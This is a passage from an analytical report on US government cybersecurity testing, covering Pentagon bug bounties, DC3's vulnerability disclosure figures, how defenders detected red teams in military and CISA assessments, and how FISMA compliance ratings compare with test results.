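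Hack the Proxy, a later contest, tested systems closer to the department's internal networks. Its targets were virtual desktops, virtual private networks (encrypted connections for remote users) and proxies, which relay traffic between a network and the internet. Researchers found 31 flaws, including one critical and nine high-severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command’s Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*. That is less than a quarter of the first contest's total, but a flaw in the equipment that lets remote staff into a network may be more useful to an intruder than dozens on a public information page.

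The future of the paid contests is uncertain. The department dissolved the Defense Digital Service, and the Cyber Crime Center (DC3) took over Hack the Pentagon and has requested fiscal 2028 funding for it, according to DC3's *Annual Report 2025*.

### The Cyber Crime Center's disclosure program

After the Hack the Pentagon contest ended, the department had no way to handle new flaws that people noticed. Chris Lynch, the Defense Digital Service's founding director, gave this as the reason for the disclosure program in The Record's *How the Pentagon learned to love vulnerability disclosure*. DC3 launched the program in November 2016. Researchers receive public recognition and a legal safe harbor, but no cash.

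At first the program covered only public websites. In January 2021, the department extended it to all of its publicly accessible systems, including databases, connected devices and industrial controls. Melissa Vice, the program's director, said the change expanded the program from 2,400 "units" to about 24 million overnight. Classified systems remain off-limits. DC3 now says the program helps protect weapon systems, among others, but researchers may test only what the public can reach, which probably excludes most of the weapons that GAO and DOT&E wrote about.

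The figures below come from DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Annual Report 2021*, *Bug Bytes December 2023*, *Annual Report 2024* and the two newer DC3 publications already named. Some figures are the difference between two running totals. An "actionable" report is one that requires a fix.

| Period | New reports | Average per month | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,749 | 979 | 48% |
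| 2022–2023 | 12,119 | 505 | 48% |
| 2024 | 4,550 | 379 | No figure |
| 2025 | 4,560 | 380 | About 45% |
| January–April 2026 | 1,262 | 316 | 40% (April only) |

DC3 credited the high volume in 2021 to the wider scope. But only 525 of that year's reports concerned the newly defined types of target, and the rest were still about websites and applications. By Vice's account, reports had already risen from about 300 a month to 900 or more in fiscal 2020, which ended before the expansion. The pandemic lockdowns, which she also mentioned, are probably the better explanation. (Her figure of 2,000 a month for fiscal 2021 is hard to square with DC3's own average.)

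Most of the flaws were minor. Critical and high-severity flaws made up about 3 percent of reports in 2021 and 4 percent, or about 183, in 2025. But in October 2018, the Army took a file-exchange service offline because of a flaw that let people bypass the department's identity cards. In April 2020, researchers found seven critical flaws in the systems of the Federal Voting Assistance Program, which helps troops and citizens abroad vote.

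DC3's counts of actionable reports are not fully consistent, so small changes in the actionable share mean little. *DoD Vulnerability Program Reaches Five-Year Milestone*, a 2021 DC3 announcement, gives the actionable share since launch as nearly 70 percent, but the annual report for the same year implies 59 percent. Between *Bug Bytes February 2026* and the April issue, the running total of actionable reports rose by 1,251, although only 717 new reports came in. DC3 may have been working through a backlog or reclassifying old reports.

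### Repairs

After DC3 has checked a report, a military headquarters orders the system's owner to fix the flaw. DC3 then tests the repair. In 2021, 6,030 repairs worked and 2,024 (25 percent) failed. Without this test, many owners would have believed they had fixed flaws that were still there.

DC3 did not publish an average time to fix vulnerabilities in its 2021 or 2025 report. The nearest public figures are for contractors, who took 55½ days on average in a pilot program, and for civilian agencies, which took 38. DOT&E estimated that attackers could exploit most new vulnerabilities within 30 days, which is less time than either group took.

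### Defense contractors

More than 300,000 companies work for the Defense Department, and foreign intelligence services often attack them instead of the department. In April 2021, DC3 and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) opened a one-year pilot in which companies volunteered some of their public systems for researchers to examine. According to DC3 and DCSA's *DIB-VDP Pilot 2021 Annual Report*, 41 companies took part, and researchers submitted 1,019 reports, 403 of them actionable. One company wrote that the heavy load from the first wave of researchers and their tools revealed configuration problems in its systems before anyone reported them.

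A permanent program followed in June 2024. It received about 745 reports by the end of that year but only 231 in all of 2025, of which 128 were actionable. Companies made 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts in 2025, according to DC3 and DCSA's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026). Reports may have declined because the first round of scrutiny removed the easiest flaws, or because researchers lost interest.

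The program remains voluntary and covers only the public web systems that each company submits. A contractor can have a clean record in it even if no one has ever examined its internal network, where the weapon designs probably are.

### Civilian agencies

In 2020, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required civilian agencies to set up vulnerability disclosure programs. It also offers agencies a shared service for handling reports, described in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform Annual Report 2022* (2023). According to SC Magazine, researchers reported about 1,300 valid flaws through the service in one year, and agencies had fixed about 85 percent of them when CISA published the figures.

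The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) found that Commerce had left some internet-accessible systems out of its vulnerability disclosure program and restricted the tools researchers could use. The department also missed repair deadlines and did not always complete the repairs. Commerce agreed to change its rules. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that in July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly advised software makers on how to run such programs. According to the NSA, they recommended a broad scope.

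### What a rising or falling count can mean

The number of reported flaws depends on how many exist, how many people look for them, how hard they look and what the rules let them test. Only the first reflects how secure the systems are, and DC3 publishes almost no data that would separate it from the others. For instance, DC3 does not know how many hours researchers spent searching, so nobody can calculate how many flaws they found per hour.

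The number of vulnerability reports can change a great deal while security hardly changes. In the first nine months of the contractor pilot, the number of actionable reports varied between 6 and 115 a month. The security of the companies' systems surely did not vary that much, and part of the variation came from new companies joining every couple of months.

One problem can also produce hundreds of reports. In 2021, researchers filed more than 450 reports about one weakness in how Akamai, a content delivery company, served some web pages. In August 2019, DC3 received 129 reports of critical flaws in one brand of remote-access software two days after a large hacker conference. Such a rise mostly shows that a flaw has become widely known, but the department can still use the reports to find which of its systems have the flaw.

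Reports may have fallen from 979 a month in 2021 to 380 in 2025 because the department's public systems became harder to break into. Alternatively, people who looked for flaws as a hobby during the pandemic may have gone back to work, or good researchers may prefer programs that pay. One student who had won DC3's monthly award told The Record that he preferred cash bounties. The share of serious flaws stayed steady, which is weak evidence against a great improvement because the worst flaws might be expected to become rarer first. However, that share also depends on which flaws researchers choose to pursue.

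Duplicate reports would be a better guide to how many flaws remain than the total number of reports. If many people independently report the same few flaws, they have probably found most of what people with their skills and access can find. If nearly every report describes a new flaw, many more probably remain. DC3's published figures do not separate duplicates from reports that were wrong.

Even a long search by thousands of people can miss a flaw that a capable state is exploiting. DC3 and DCSA's *Myte Byte March 2026* (2026) warned contractors of a critical flaw in widely used Cisco network equipment. A state-linked group had been exploiting it since 2023, before the manufacturer or the public knew of it. The department's disclosure program was running during that time, as was the contractors' program from 2024.

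Estimates of money saved are even weaker evidence. DC3 and DCSA estimated that the contractor program prevented $2 million in losses in 2025 if companies would have caught the intrusions early, and $97.7 million in the worst case. Both figures assume that someone would have exploited every reported flaw once a year. In its 2024 report, DC3 estimated the potential savings to contractors at about $475 billion.

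### AI-generated reports

AI could lead to more good reports by helping researchers find flaws, or more worthless ones by making it easy to write plausible reports about flaws that do not exist. DC3's figures show no surge of either kind through April 2026. DC3 received between 232 and 409 reports a month from October 2025 to April 2026, and its monthly average was lower in the first four months of 2026 than in 2025.

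The quality of the reports may have declined. About 61 percent were unactionable in February 2026 and 60 percent in April, compared with roughly 55 percent in 2025. Two months with a few hundred reports each are limited evidence, and DC3 does not publish how many of its reports were written with AI.

The effect was plainer among software maintainers, who by July 2026 were receiving more AI-assisted reports than they could handle, according to *Policy Pulse*. In August, the newsletter described a system of AI agents, built by the security company Mandiant, that had found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days during one investigation.

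Mandiant's system examines source code. Outsiders seldom have the source code of a Defense Department website, but anyone can read the code of the open-source software that many websites run on. That may be why maintainers felt the change first. If so, DC3 could later receive more reports about unpatched department systems, or the number of reports could stay the same if the owners patch promptly.

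## How often defenders detected and stopped the testers

Defenders usually failed to notice the red teams that broke into US weapons and military networks, and when they did notice, they often reacted too slowly. DOT&E called detection rates low for years, mostly without giving numbers. Its findings are also hard to compare with other testers' because "detection" can mean any of four things:

- Alarm: software flagged or recorded the activity.
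- Notice: a person saw the alarm, the record or the effects.
- Recognition: someone understood that the activity was an attack.
- Interruption: defenders ended the attack before it reached its objective.

An attack can also fail without anyone noticing it. In 2022, a CISA red team gained lasting access to the network of a large critical infrastructure organization, moved between its sites and got close to its most sensitive business systems. Multi-factor authentication kept the team out of one of those systems, and the team ran out of time to attack another, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023). The advisory credited the organization with "a mature cyber posture". The blocked log-in is evidence of good protection but not of detection, because multi-factor authentication works whether or not anyone is watching.

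### Alarms that nobody read

In some of the weapon tests that GAO studied, intrusion detection software correctly flagged the test team's activity, but the users did not know it had. One system's warning indicator was always "red", and its operators were used to ignoring it. Retraining them would probably not have helped much unless someone also reduced the number of false warnings. In several other tests, the logs contained evidence of the attack, but operators did not review them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing logs.

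GAO also described a team that worked for several weeks without being detected, though intruders spent far longer, 14 months or more, in the networks of the Office of Personnel Management. Another test team was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and the defenders still did not discover it. That result is more worrying because the testers' skill at hiding can't explain it.

Many attacks on military networks probably raised no alarm. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E reported that defenders relied mainly on tools that look for signatures, which are traces of known attacks. Such tools are less likely to flag the built-in software and stolen passwords that red teams preferred. A year later, DOT&E said few defenders had the tools to detect unusual behavior, which is often the only sign of an intruder using these methods.

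The Defense Department tried to improve detection with the Host-Based Security System, software that monitors individual computers. The software helped only after extensive adjustment and operator training, according to *Information Assurance*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2009 report. The fiscal 2010 chapter, *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, reported preliminary evidence of more detections. But most of the installations DOT&E observed in fiscal 2011 and 2012 were set up incorrectly or ineffectively, according to the 2011 chapter of the same name and the 2012 chapter, *Information Assurance and Interoperability*.

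Defenders can also miss alarms because they think someone else is watching. In its fiscal 2004 chapter, *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, DOT&E said that local operators were less vigilant because they wrongly assumed remote monitoring was always effective. CISA found a similar mistake in SILENTSHIELD nearly two decades later.

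### Attacks mistaken for ordinary faults

One test team rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack that disables a system, and the weapon was briefly unable to carry out its mission. According to GAO, the operators told the testers they had not suspected a cyberattack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

DOT&E found the same problem in fiscal 2012 exercises. When red teams used more disruptive attacks, participants sometimes blamed poor maintenance, a slow system or the artificial conditions of the exercise. They ignored significant events or did not report them, so network defenders and commanders did not learn what was happening. In several cases, participants also skipped what they considered a slow and cumbersome procedure for confirming whether a red team had caused an event.

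Some of this confusion would disappear in a real conflict, when nobody could blame the exercise. But the other explanations would remain, and operators of an unreliable system would still have good reason to assume that the latest failure was another fault.

In a fiscal 2015 exercise, by contrast, an operator noticed an unusual change in a display of the military situation. The operator reported the change while correcting the errors and quickly told the network defenders, who stopped the attack, according to DOT&E.

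### Responses that came too late

DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2014, local defenders detected intrusions and began responding in over half of the assessments. They did so by reviewing network and sensor logs, and they coordinated with the regional organizations that defend the wider network. In many cases, though, they were too slow to stop an intermediate or advanced attacker from moving to another part of the network or gaining greater privileges.

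An exercise the next year shows how this can happen. Defenders identified an intrusion and worked together to shut down the red team's access point, but by then the team had established itself elsewhere. If the defenders had assumed they had succeeded and stopped looking, the intrusion would have continued.

GAO described similar failures in weapon tests. In one test, operators noticed the team's attempts to get in and tried to block them, but the team easily got around the defenses. In another, operators needed outside help to restore a system the team had compromised. Some operators could not respond effectively even after the testers told them about the attack.

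How quickly defenders act depends partly on how they are organized. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E said that poor coordination among the many groups that defend military networks had contributed to missed chances to detect red teams. US Cyber Command's Cyber Protection Teams, which reinforce local defenders, were often slow to arrive and gave little help when they did. But DOT&E had recently seen several perform well when they worked with "hunt teams", which search a network for intruders without waiting for an alarm.

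Training together seems to help defenders. In July and August 2015, DOT&E compared Cyber Protection Teams that had trained together with others that had not, and reported that the trained teams performed significantly better in early results. The comparison was probably small, because the pilot course had included only three 15-person teams.

### Turbo Challenge 2014

The clearest public example of successful defense comes from US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies around the world. During its Turbo Challenge 2014 exercise, an opposing force playing an intermediate-level attacker tried to disrupt missions on the command's network. Skilled local defenders and security-conscious users and administrators prevented the disruption. DOT&E called this "one of the few times" that a combatant command had quickly detected such an attack and responded well enough to stop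 it.

DOT&E credited four practices:

- The command required strong passwords and safe storage of them, and enforced the rules.
- It hardened the servers that faced the outside world.
- It reviewed network logs consistently, using automated scripts.
- It had effective processes for reporting and responding to incidents.

Good passwords and hardened servers can slow an attacker down, which gives defenders more time. The automated log reviews address the problem GAO found in several weapon tests, where the evidence existed but nobody looked at it. The reporting process lets a user who notices something strange tell someone who can act.

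DOT&E didn't publish how far the red team got, how long the defenders took or how much each practice contributed. The result is also weak evidence of how the defenders would do against an advanced attacker. In the same chapter, DOT&E warned that determined attackers could probably still gain a foothold in most of the department's networks. But Turbo Challenge shows that the failures elsewhere were not inevitable, at least against an intermediate attacker.

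### A three-month test of an infrastructure operator

The most detailed public record of defenders countering the testers is CISA's November 2024 advisory, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. It describes a test lasting about three months that CISA ran on another critical infrastructure organization, at the organization's request.

The team first sent phishing messages to 13 people. One recipient ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team hadn't known about kept the team from getting in. The organization's security software also raised an alert, but its defenders didn't read it or act on it.

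The team then found a web server with a known flaw. The team entered the network using a hidden remote-control program already on the server, probably left over from an outside researcher's work under the organization's vulnerability disclosure program. Because the flaw was serious, CISA sent the organization an official warning about it. The organization's security staff had already reported the flaw to management, which had accepted the risk.

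After CISA's warning, the defenders searched and found much of the team's activity on Linux computers. They took the affected website off the public internet but left the server running, and formally declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off most of the team's access, until the team had working tools on only four machines. The team had to spend time rebuilding its access, but it still reached some of the sensitive business systems.

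The defenders noticed in network traffic records that someone was using a powerful log-in key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. But they began looking only after a warning that the victim of a real attack might never receive. They also missed the team's activity on the organization's Windows network, and the team remained undetected for months on some older machines that had no security software.

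The defenders recognized the attack, but to stop it they would have had to shut down a critical server, which would have disabled hundreds of systems. Eventually, the red team and its contacts inside the organization agreed that the defenders would watch the team without blocking it. The access the team gained after that is therefore poor evidence of what the defenders could have prevented.

In the last phase, the team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. CISA's advisory describes 12 of them, which fall into three groups:

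| Reaction | What the team did |
|---|---|
| The organization acted against the team | Mapped the network's accounts and computers; sent out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data; made a workstation send suspicious traffic to an outside machine; ran simulated ransomware |
| An automatic control responded, but CISA identified no human response | Locked administrators out of their accounts; created an administrator account on a workstation; did the same on a server; put a well-known malicious file on a central server |
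| The organization did not detect the action | Scanned the internal network; created accounts with control of the whole Windows domain; used such an account to spread between machines; made a central server connect to an outside machine |

Even the first group had partial failures. A filter probably blocked the team's first attempt to send out the data, but a second succeeded, and the organization cut off the team's access to the machine hours later. When the simulated ransomware appeared, only two of nine users reported it, though those reports were enough for the defenders to identify every affected machine. Five of the nine probably rebooted their computers, and one kept closing the program and continued working.

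The organization had bought software that could send an alert when someone created a new domain administrator, but the alert was switched off, and only the test revealed this. After the organization switched it on and the team repeated the action, the alert worked.

The results are approximate because the team could not see all of the organization's responses and had no neutral observers to help assess them. The defenders probably also knew by then that a red team was in their network, so they may have been more alert than usual.

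### Detection rates in DOT&E's annual reports

DOT&E said in fiscal 2004 that its test agencies had begun to collect data on detection, and it promised results in the next year's report. Its later public descriptions were mostly in words:

| Fiscal year | What DOT&E reported about detection |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Defenders detected few long intrusions but had improved somewhat against short ones |
| 2010 | Their ability to detect and react to intrusions "remained poor" |
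| 2011 | Detection rates "remained low", and defenders had minimal ability to detect later misuse of data |
| 2012 | The same as in 2011 |
| 2014 | Local defenders detected intrusions and began a response in over half of assessments |
| 2015 | Defenders continued to show "low detection rates" |
| 2016 | Red teams imitating moderate or weaker attackers routinely went undetected for long periods |

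Red teams were limited in what they could disrupt, so defenders rarely faced an emergency that forced them to find an intruder, according to DOT&E's *Information Assurance* for fiscal 2006. This affects the results less for spying, since a real spy would also try to avoid disruption. The tests may have made sabotage look harder to detect than it would be, although the participants in 2012 often misread disruptive attacks too.

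Most assessments in fiscal 2013 included only local defenders, according to DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* for that year. The department had by then moved much of its network defense to regional and national organizations, which did most of the detecting. In fiscal 2014, the regional defenders took part in half of the assessed exercises, so the better result that year may come partly from a fairer test.

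Red teams found it increasingly hard to keep their access in fiscal 2018, as Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019) also reported. This suggests that defenders were finding and removing some of them, though a routine patch or password change can also shut an intruder out. By fiscal 2023 defenders were stopping more attacks in time, but DOT&E did not publish how many more.

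### Ten chances to notice an intruder

DOT&E's "low" rates and its "over half" can both be right, because defenders who miss most of an attacker's actions may still catch one of them. Suppose an intruder has to take ten steps, and the defenders have a 10 percent chance of detecting each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the defenders have about a 65 percent chance of detecting at least one.

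A detection at the tenth step may be too late, though, and the chance of detecting at least one of the first five steps is only about 41 percent. If the 10 percent is the chance that a step sets off an alarm, and people read only half the alarms, the chance that anyone notices any of the ten steps falls from 65 to about 40 percent.

The bigger problem is that the chances of detecting each step are not independent. If nobody reads the logs, defenders will miss every step that appears only there. If their tools look only for known malicious software, they may miss every step an intruder takes with a stolen password and ordinary programs. Intruders also reuse methods that work. In the three-month test, CISA's team repeatedly used its preferred method of moving between Windows machines, and defenders who could not detect it the first time were unlikely to detect it later.

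Suppose instead that nobody is watching four out of five networks, so the chance of detection on those is zero, while defenders on the fifth have a 50 percent chance of detecting each step. The average chance per step is still 10 percent. But the overall chance of at least one detection is about 20 percent rather than 65, because the intruder is almost certain to be noticed on the fifth network and certain not to be noticed on the others.

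Dependence can also help defenders once they have found something. After CISA warned the infrastructure operator about its web server, the defenders started searching, and one discovery led to others. The first detection is therefore worth more than a count of detected steps would suggest, if someone recognizes it as part of an attack and keeps looking.

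## Compliance ratings compared with test results

In fiscal 2014, the military networks that DOT&E assessed met more than 85 percent of the relevant security standards overall, but their defenders generally did poorly against red teams. Compliance ratings measure whether an organization has the required safeguards and manages them properly, while red-team tests show whether an attacker can get past them.

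### The Risk Management Framework

The Defense Department adopted its Risk Management Framework in 2014. Like the process it replaced, the framework calls for a long series of security controls, but the department applied it more widely to weapons. According to GAO, it has six steps:

1. Categorize the system.
2. Select security controls.
3. Implement the controls.
4. Assess the controls.
5. Authorize the system.
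6. Monitor the controls.

At the fifth step, a senior official reviews the assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, the official grants an authorization to operate, which lets people use the system. The official can authorize a system that has known weaknesses. In the invented Ledger example, the Army could have authorized the system after deciding not to limit what clerks could change. An authorization shows that someone accepted the risk, but not how large the risk was.

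Programs may choose the controls that suit their systems, which makes sense because an aircraft and a payroll system face different dangers. But GAO noted that programs need knowledgeable staff to choose well. These staff have to understand the weapon, the acquisition process and cybersecurity, and most of the programs and test organizations GAO interviewed had trouble hiring and keeping them.

### FISMA maturity levels

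Before 2014, inspectors general mostly answered yes-or-no questions for their annual reviews, such as whether an agency had given its staff security training. The 2014 version of FISMA required them to judge whether the agency's program was effective as well. They now rate each part of the program on a five-level scale, described in CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). (CIGIE is the inspectors general's joint council.)

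| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | The process is new or undocumented. |
| 2 | Defined | The agency has documented the process but does not follow it consistently. |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | The process is standard practice, and the agency enforces it. |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency uses measurements to monitor how well the process works. |
| 5 | Optimized | The agency continuously improves the process and automates the monitoring. |

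The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, considers level 4 effective. An inspector general can choose a different threshold if the agency's mission and resources justify it. A small agency with simple systems might qualify as effective below level 4, while an intelligence agency might need level 5. Two agencies whose programs are rated effective may therefore have met different standards.

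Ratings also depend on how the scores are combined. Until fiscal 2023, the most common level in a group of questions became the group's rating. In CIGIE's example, an agency at level 2 on three questions and level 4 on the other four got a 4, although its average was about 3.1. Inspectors general now start from averages and consider other evidence, including security incidents and the results of cybersecurity reviews.

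An average can still hide a serious weakness. An agency rated at level 4 on 19 questions but at level 1 on its control of administrator accounts would average 3.85. An inspector general could reasonably call the agency's security program effective, even though a red team might need only the administrator accounts to succeed.

FISMA requires inspectors general to test security practices on a representative sample of systems, but not to have anyone attack them.

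### How many agencies had effective programs

In fiscal 2023, inspectors general rated the information security programs of 51 of 84 agencies effective, or about 61 percent. The counts below come from OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). The numbers of agencies come from CIGIE, whose data begin in 2020. OMB reports every year, so a newer count may exist.

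| Fiscal year | Large agencies rated effective | Smaller agencies rated effective | All agencies rated effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 2020 | 7 of 24 | 45 of 62 | 52 of 86 (60%) |
| 2021 | 5 of 24 | 50 of 62 | 55 of 86 (64%) |
| 2022 | 8 of 24 | 43 of 60 | 51 of 84 (61%) |
| 2023 | 8 of 24 | 43 of 60 | 51 of 84 (61%) |

The overall percentage makes the results look better than they are because it gives a small commission the same weight as the Treasury. Only a third of the large agencies had effective programs in 2023, compared with 72 percent of the smaller ones. CIGIE suggested that large agencies have more difficulty because they must apply the same practices across many bureaus.

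GAO found that eight of the 23 large civilian agencies had effective programs in fiscal 2022. OMB also counted eight among all the large agencies that year, so the Defense Department probably was not rated effective, unless OMB left it out. The department's fiscal 2025 rating is also missing from its inspector general's advisory, *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

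OMB also scores agencies out of 100, using information from their chief information officers. In fiscal 2023, 12 agencies scored above 90, up from one the year before. Only eight large agencies had effective ratings from their inspectors general, so at least four of the 12 high scorers did not. The two ratings measure different things, and seeing only one could give a reader the wrong impression of those agencies.

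Results for individual agencies since then have been mixed:

- The Environmental Protection Agency reached level 4 for fiscal 2025. Its inspector general used 25 metrics from OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) and rated the agency at level 4 on 19 of them. The agency still had deficiencies in areas including data loss prevention, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).
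- The Small Business Administration had written policies but did not follow them consistently, according to its inspector general's summary, SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. It fell below the standard in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating for incident response, FedScoop reported.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs failed its fiscal 2025 audit and disputed the findings, FedScoop reported.
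- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still had an ineffective program in fiscal 2026 despite some improvements, according to Bracken (2026), in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*.

### Weak links in a mostly compliant network

DOT&E's fiscal 2014 result is the best direct evidence on how compliance relates to test results, because the same assessment program measured both compliance and defense against attack. Compliance had improved since the year before in all but two areas: security design and configuration, and identification and authentication (which includes passwords). Those exceptions mattered because red teams routinely used stolen credentials to spread through the networks.

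DOT&E concluded that a network is "only as secure as its weakest link" and that a dedicated attacker would probably get in unless compliance approached 100 percent. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being sound, meaning an attacker can't easily take it over. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, and on average ten will be unsound. At 99.9 percent per account, the chance that all are sound rises to about 37 percent, and at 99.99 percent, to about 90 percent.

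The attacker still has to find an unsound account. If 99 percent of accounts are sound, an attacker who tries 50 at random has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one unsound account, and one who tries 200 has about an 87 percent chance. A few unsound accounts therefore help patient attackers more than hurried ones.

Accounts aren't always independent, however. If software rejects weak passwords on every account and is 99 percent likely to work, the chance that no account has a weak password is also 99 percent. Automatic enforcement can therefore prevent weak passwords much more reliably than asking 1,000 people to follow a rule.

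The weakest-link argument also assumes that an attacker needs only one weakness. If an attacker had to defeat three independent defenses, each 85 percent likely to hold, the chance of defeating all three would be about 0.3 percent. (DOT&E's 85 percent is the share of standards met, not the probability that a defense will hold.) In practice, the defenses were far from independent, because one stolen password could get a red team past several of them at once.

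DOT&E published only the overall compliance figure, not one for each network, so readers can't tell from the public chapter whether networks with 95 percent compliance resisted attack better than those with 80 percent. DOT&E concluded from its finding that users and defenders had to learn to carry out their missions with an intruder in the network.

### Confidence based on lists of controls

Many of the program officials GAO interviewed for its 2018 audit said their weapons were secure, including some whose programs had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one Defense Department agency were also confident in their systems, but they could not point to test results and instead gave GAO a list of the security controls they had installed.

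A checklist of security controls can be accurate and still mislead. One weapon limited what each user could do, so an inspector could have correctly marked that control as present. But the weapon's unencrypted internal traffic exposed an administrator's password, so the limits provided little protection. A checklist that scored access limits and encryption separately would still have given the weapon credit for the limits.

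Some officials whose programs had been tested doubted the results because, they said, the testers had been given more information about the system, or more access to it, than a real adversary would have. Test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected this objection because real adversaries don't have the testers' limits on time and money. The objection is reasonable when applied to how quickly an outsider could get in, but it is a much weaker defense of the controls themselves, because a control that fails only when the attacker knows the design will probably fail against a state that has spent years studying it.

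Officials may also lack the information to judge the risk. Staff of one heavily connected weapon program told GAO that their system was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification rules kept them from learning about vulnerabilities in the systems it connected to. An official who authorized that weapon would have accepted a risk that nobody in the program could fully assess.

### What controls prevent

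DOT&E found that some beginner and intermediate attack techniques worked less often in fiscal 2014 and credited better compliance, such as timelier patching. Better recognition of phishing and better settings at the edge of the network also stopped several attempted intrusions.

Two real incidents in OMB's report for fiscal 2023 also show the value of ordinary controls. At the Transportation Department, attackers got in through an unpatched critical vulnerability and may have exposed the personal information of 237,000 people. At the Treasury, attackers working for a foreign state obtained the login of an employee in an inspector general's office and had access to the account for about 15 hours. OMB reported that layered defenses kept them from reaching any information. But the attackers did not try to install malicious software or move to other systems, so the incident is limited evidence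 of how well the Treasury would resist a more persistent intruder.

Officials told GAO that controls are "necessary, but not sufficient" and that penetration tests are a better indicator of security than compliance paperwork. If they are right, a bad compliance result can reveal more than a good one, at least when it concerns a weakness that attackers use. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* that six of seven sampled IRS systems had critical vulnerabilities that the agency had not fixed within the required 30 days. The sample is small, but one vulnerable system could be enough for an attacker.

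Other compliance failures are harder to interpret. MeriTalk reported that two of the Defense Department's four largest IT business programs had no approved cybersecurity strategy. Their systems could still have been well defended, although a program without a strategy is more likely to have overlooked something.

### Where ratings and tests agree

FISMA ratings identify some of the weaknesses that red teams exploit. From 2021 to 2023, inspectors general consistently gave agencies low ratings for configuration settings, fixing known flaws and controlling privileged accounts. Red teams exploited weaknesses in all three areas on military networks, and CISA used old administrator passwords in its SILENTSHIELD assessment.

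The ratings for incident response are harder to reconcile with the tests. From 2020 to 2023, agencies averaged 3.49 out of 5 for responding to incidents, their highest score for any security function. Yet defenders in the most detailed tests of civilian agencies missed nearly everything the testers did. An agency can have good procedures for responding to incidents it detects and still fail to detect most of them. The tests also covered only a few agencies, which may have been worse than average.

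OMB's scores can be misleading about how well agencies detect intrusions. In fiscal 2023, 96 percent of civilian agencies improved their scores in the "Detect" category, which partly measured their progress on conducting penetration tests and red-team exercises. An agency could therefore raise its score by holding a red-team exercise, even if its defenders failed to detect the red team. Inspectors general, meanwhile, lowered their average rating for incident detection and analysis by 6 percent between 2021 and 2023.

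### Whether ratings predict break-ins

A good study would compare each agency's rating with how well it withstood attacks by similar red teams, accounting for the agency's size and attractiveness as a target. The public data are poorly suited to this comparison because CIGIE removed agencies' names from its analysis, CISA did not name the agency in SILENTSHIELD, and the Defense Department's data are classified. CIGIE's statistical analysis examined whether ratings for individual security functions were related to the overall rating, so it provides no evidence about break-ins.

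Counting reported incidents would be easier but could give the wrong answer, because an agency that improves its monitoring may appear to become less secure. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, 9.9 percent more than the year before, and attributed the increase mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Case histories, such as the audits of the Office of Personnel Management before its breach, can show that auditors identified a real danger, but a few cases can't establish how often ratings predict break-ins.

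### Moving ratings toward tested performance

The Defense Department has changed both its inspections and its authorization process. In March 2024, the headquarters responsible for defending its networks replaced its old readiness inspections with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments. The new assessments give more weight to the weaknesses attackers are most likely to use, which partly addresses the weakest-link problem. But they are still inspections, so they provide only indirect evidence of how defenders would perform in an attack.

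In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework. The department said the old framework relied too much on static checklists and manual work. The new process has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and puts more emphasis on automation, continuous monitoring and testing based on real threats. Continuous monitoring could catch a setting that changes the day after an inspection, but it finds only the problems it is set up to look for.

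Changes to the civilian ratings have been slower. GAO recommended a more precise scale than "effective" or "not effective", but OMB disagreed that the existing scale was too imprecise. In January 2024, after agencies and inspectors general complained that some metrics did not accurately evaluate their programs, GAO recommended metrics that better accounted for risk, staffing and agency size. A year later, OMB said it was acting on the recommendations but gave no details.

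Even a better rating would not force agencies to improve. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reported that more than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services. The inspector general who found this said CISA lacked the power to compel agencies to comply. In September 2026, GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reported that only seven of 22 large civilian agencies had fully met OMB's requirements for listing their networked devices. OMB had not yet issued updated guidance for fiscal 2026, which ended that month.

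## What the government publishes and what it classifies

Public documents about red team attacks on US government systems usually either name the system or describe how the attack went and what flaws it exposed, but seldom do both. The fullest accounts are in classified reports.

| Kind of document | Who can read it | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test report | Officials and lawmakers with clearance | At most its title and date |
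| Restricted edition | Officials and lawmakers | Little more than that it exists |
| Public summary | Anyone | The system's name and a general judgment |
| Anonymous advisory or audit | Anyone | The course of the attack, but not whose system it was |

Restricted editions contain "controlled unclassified information", which the government does not consider secret but still keeps from the general public.

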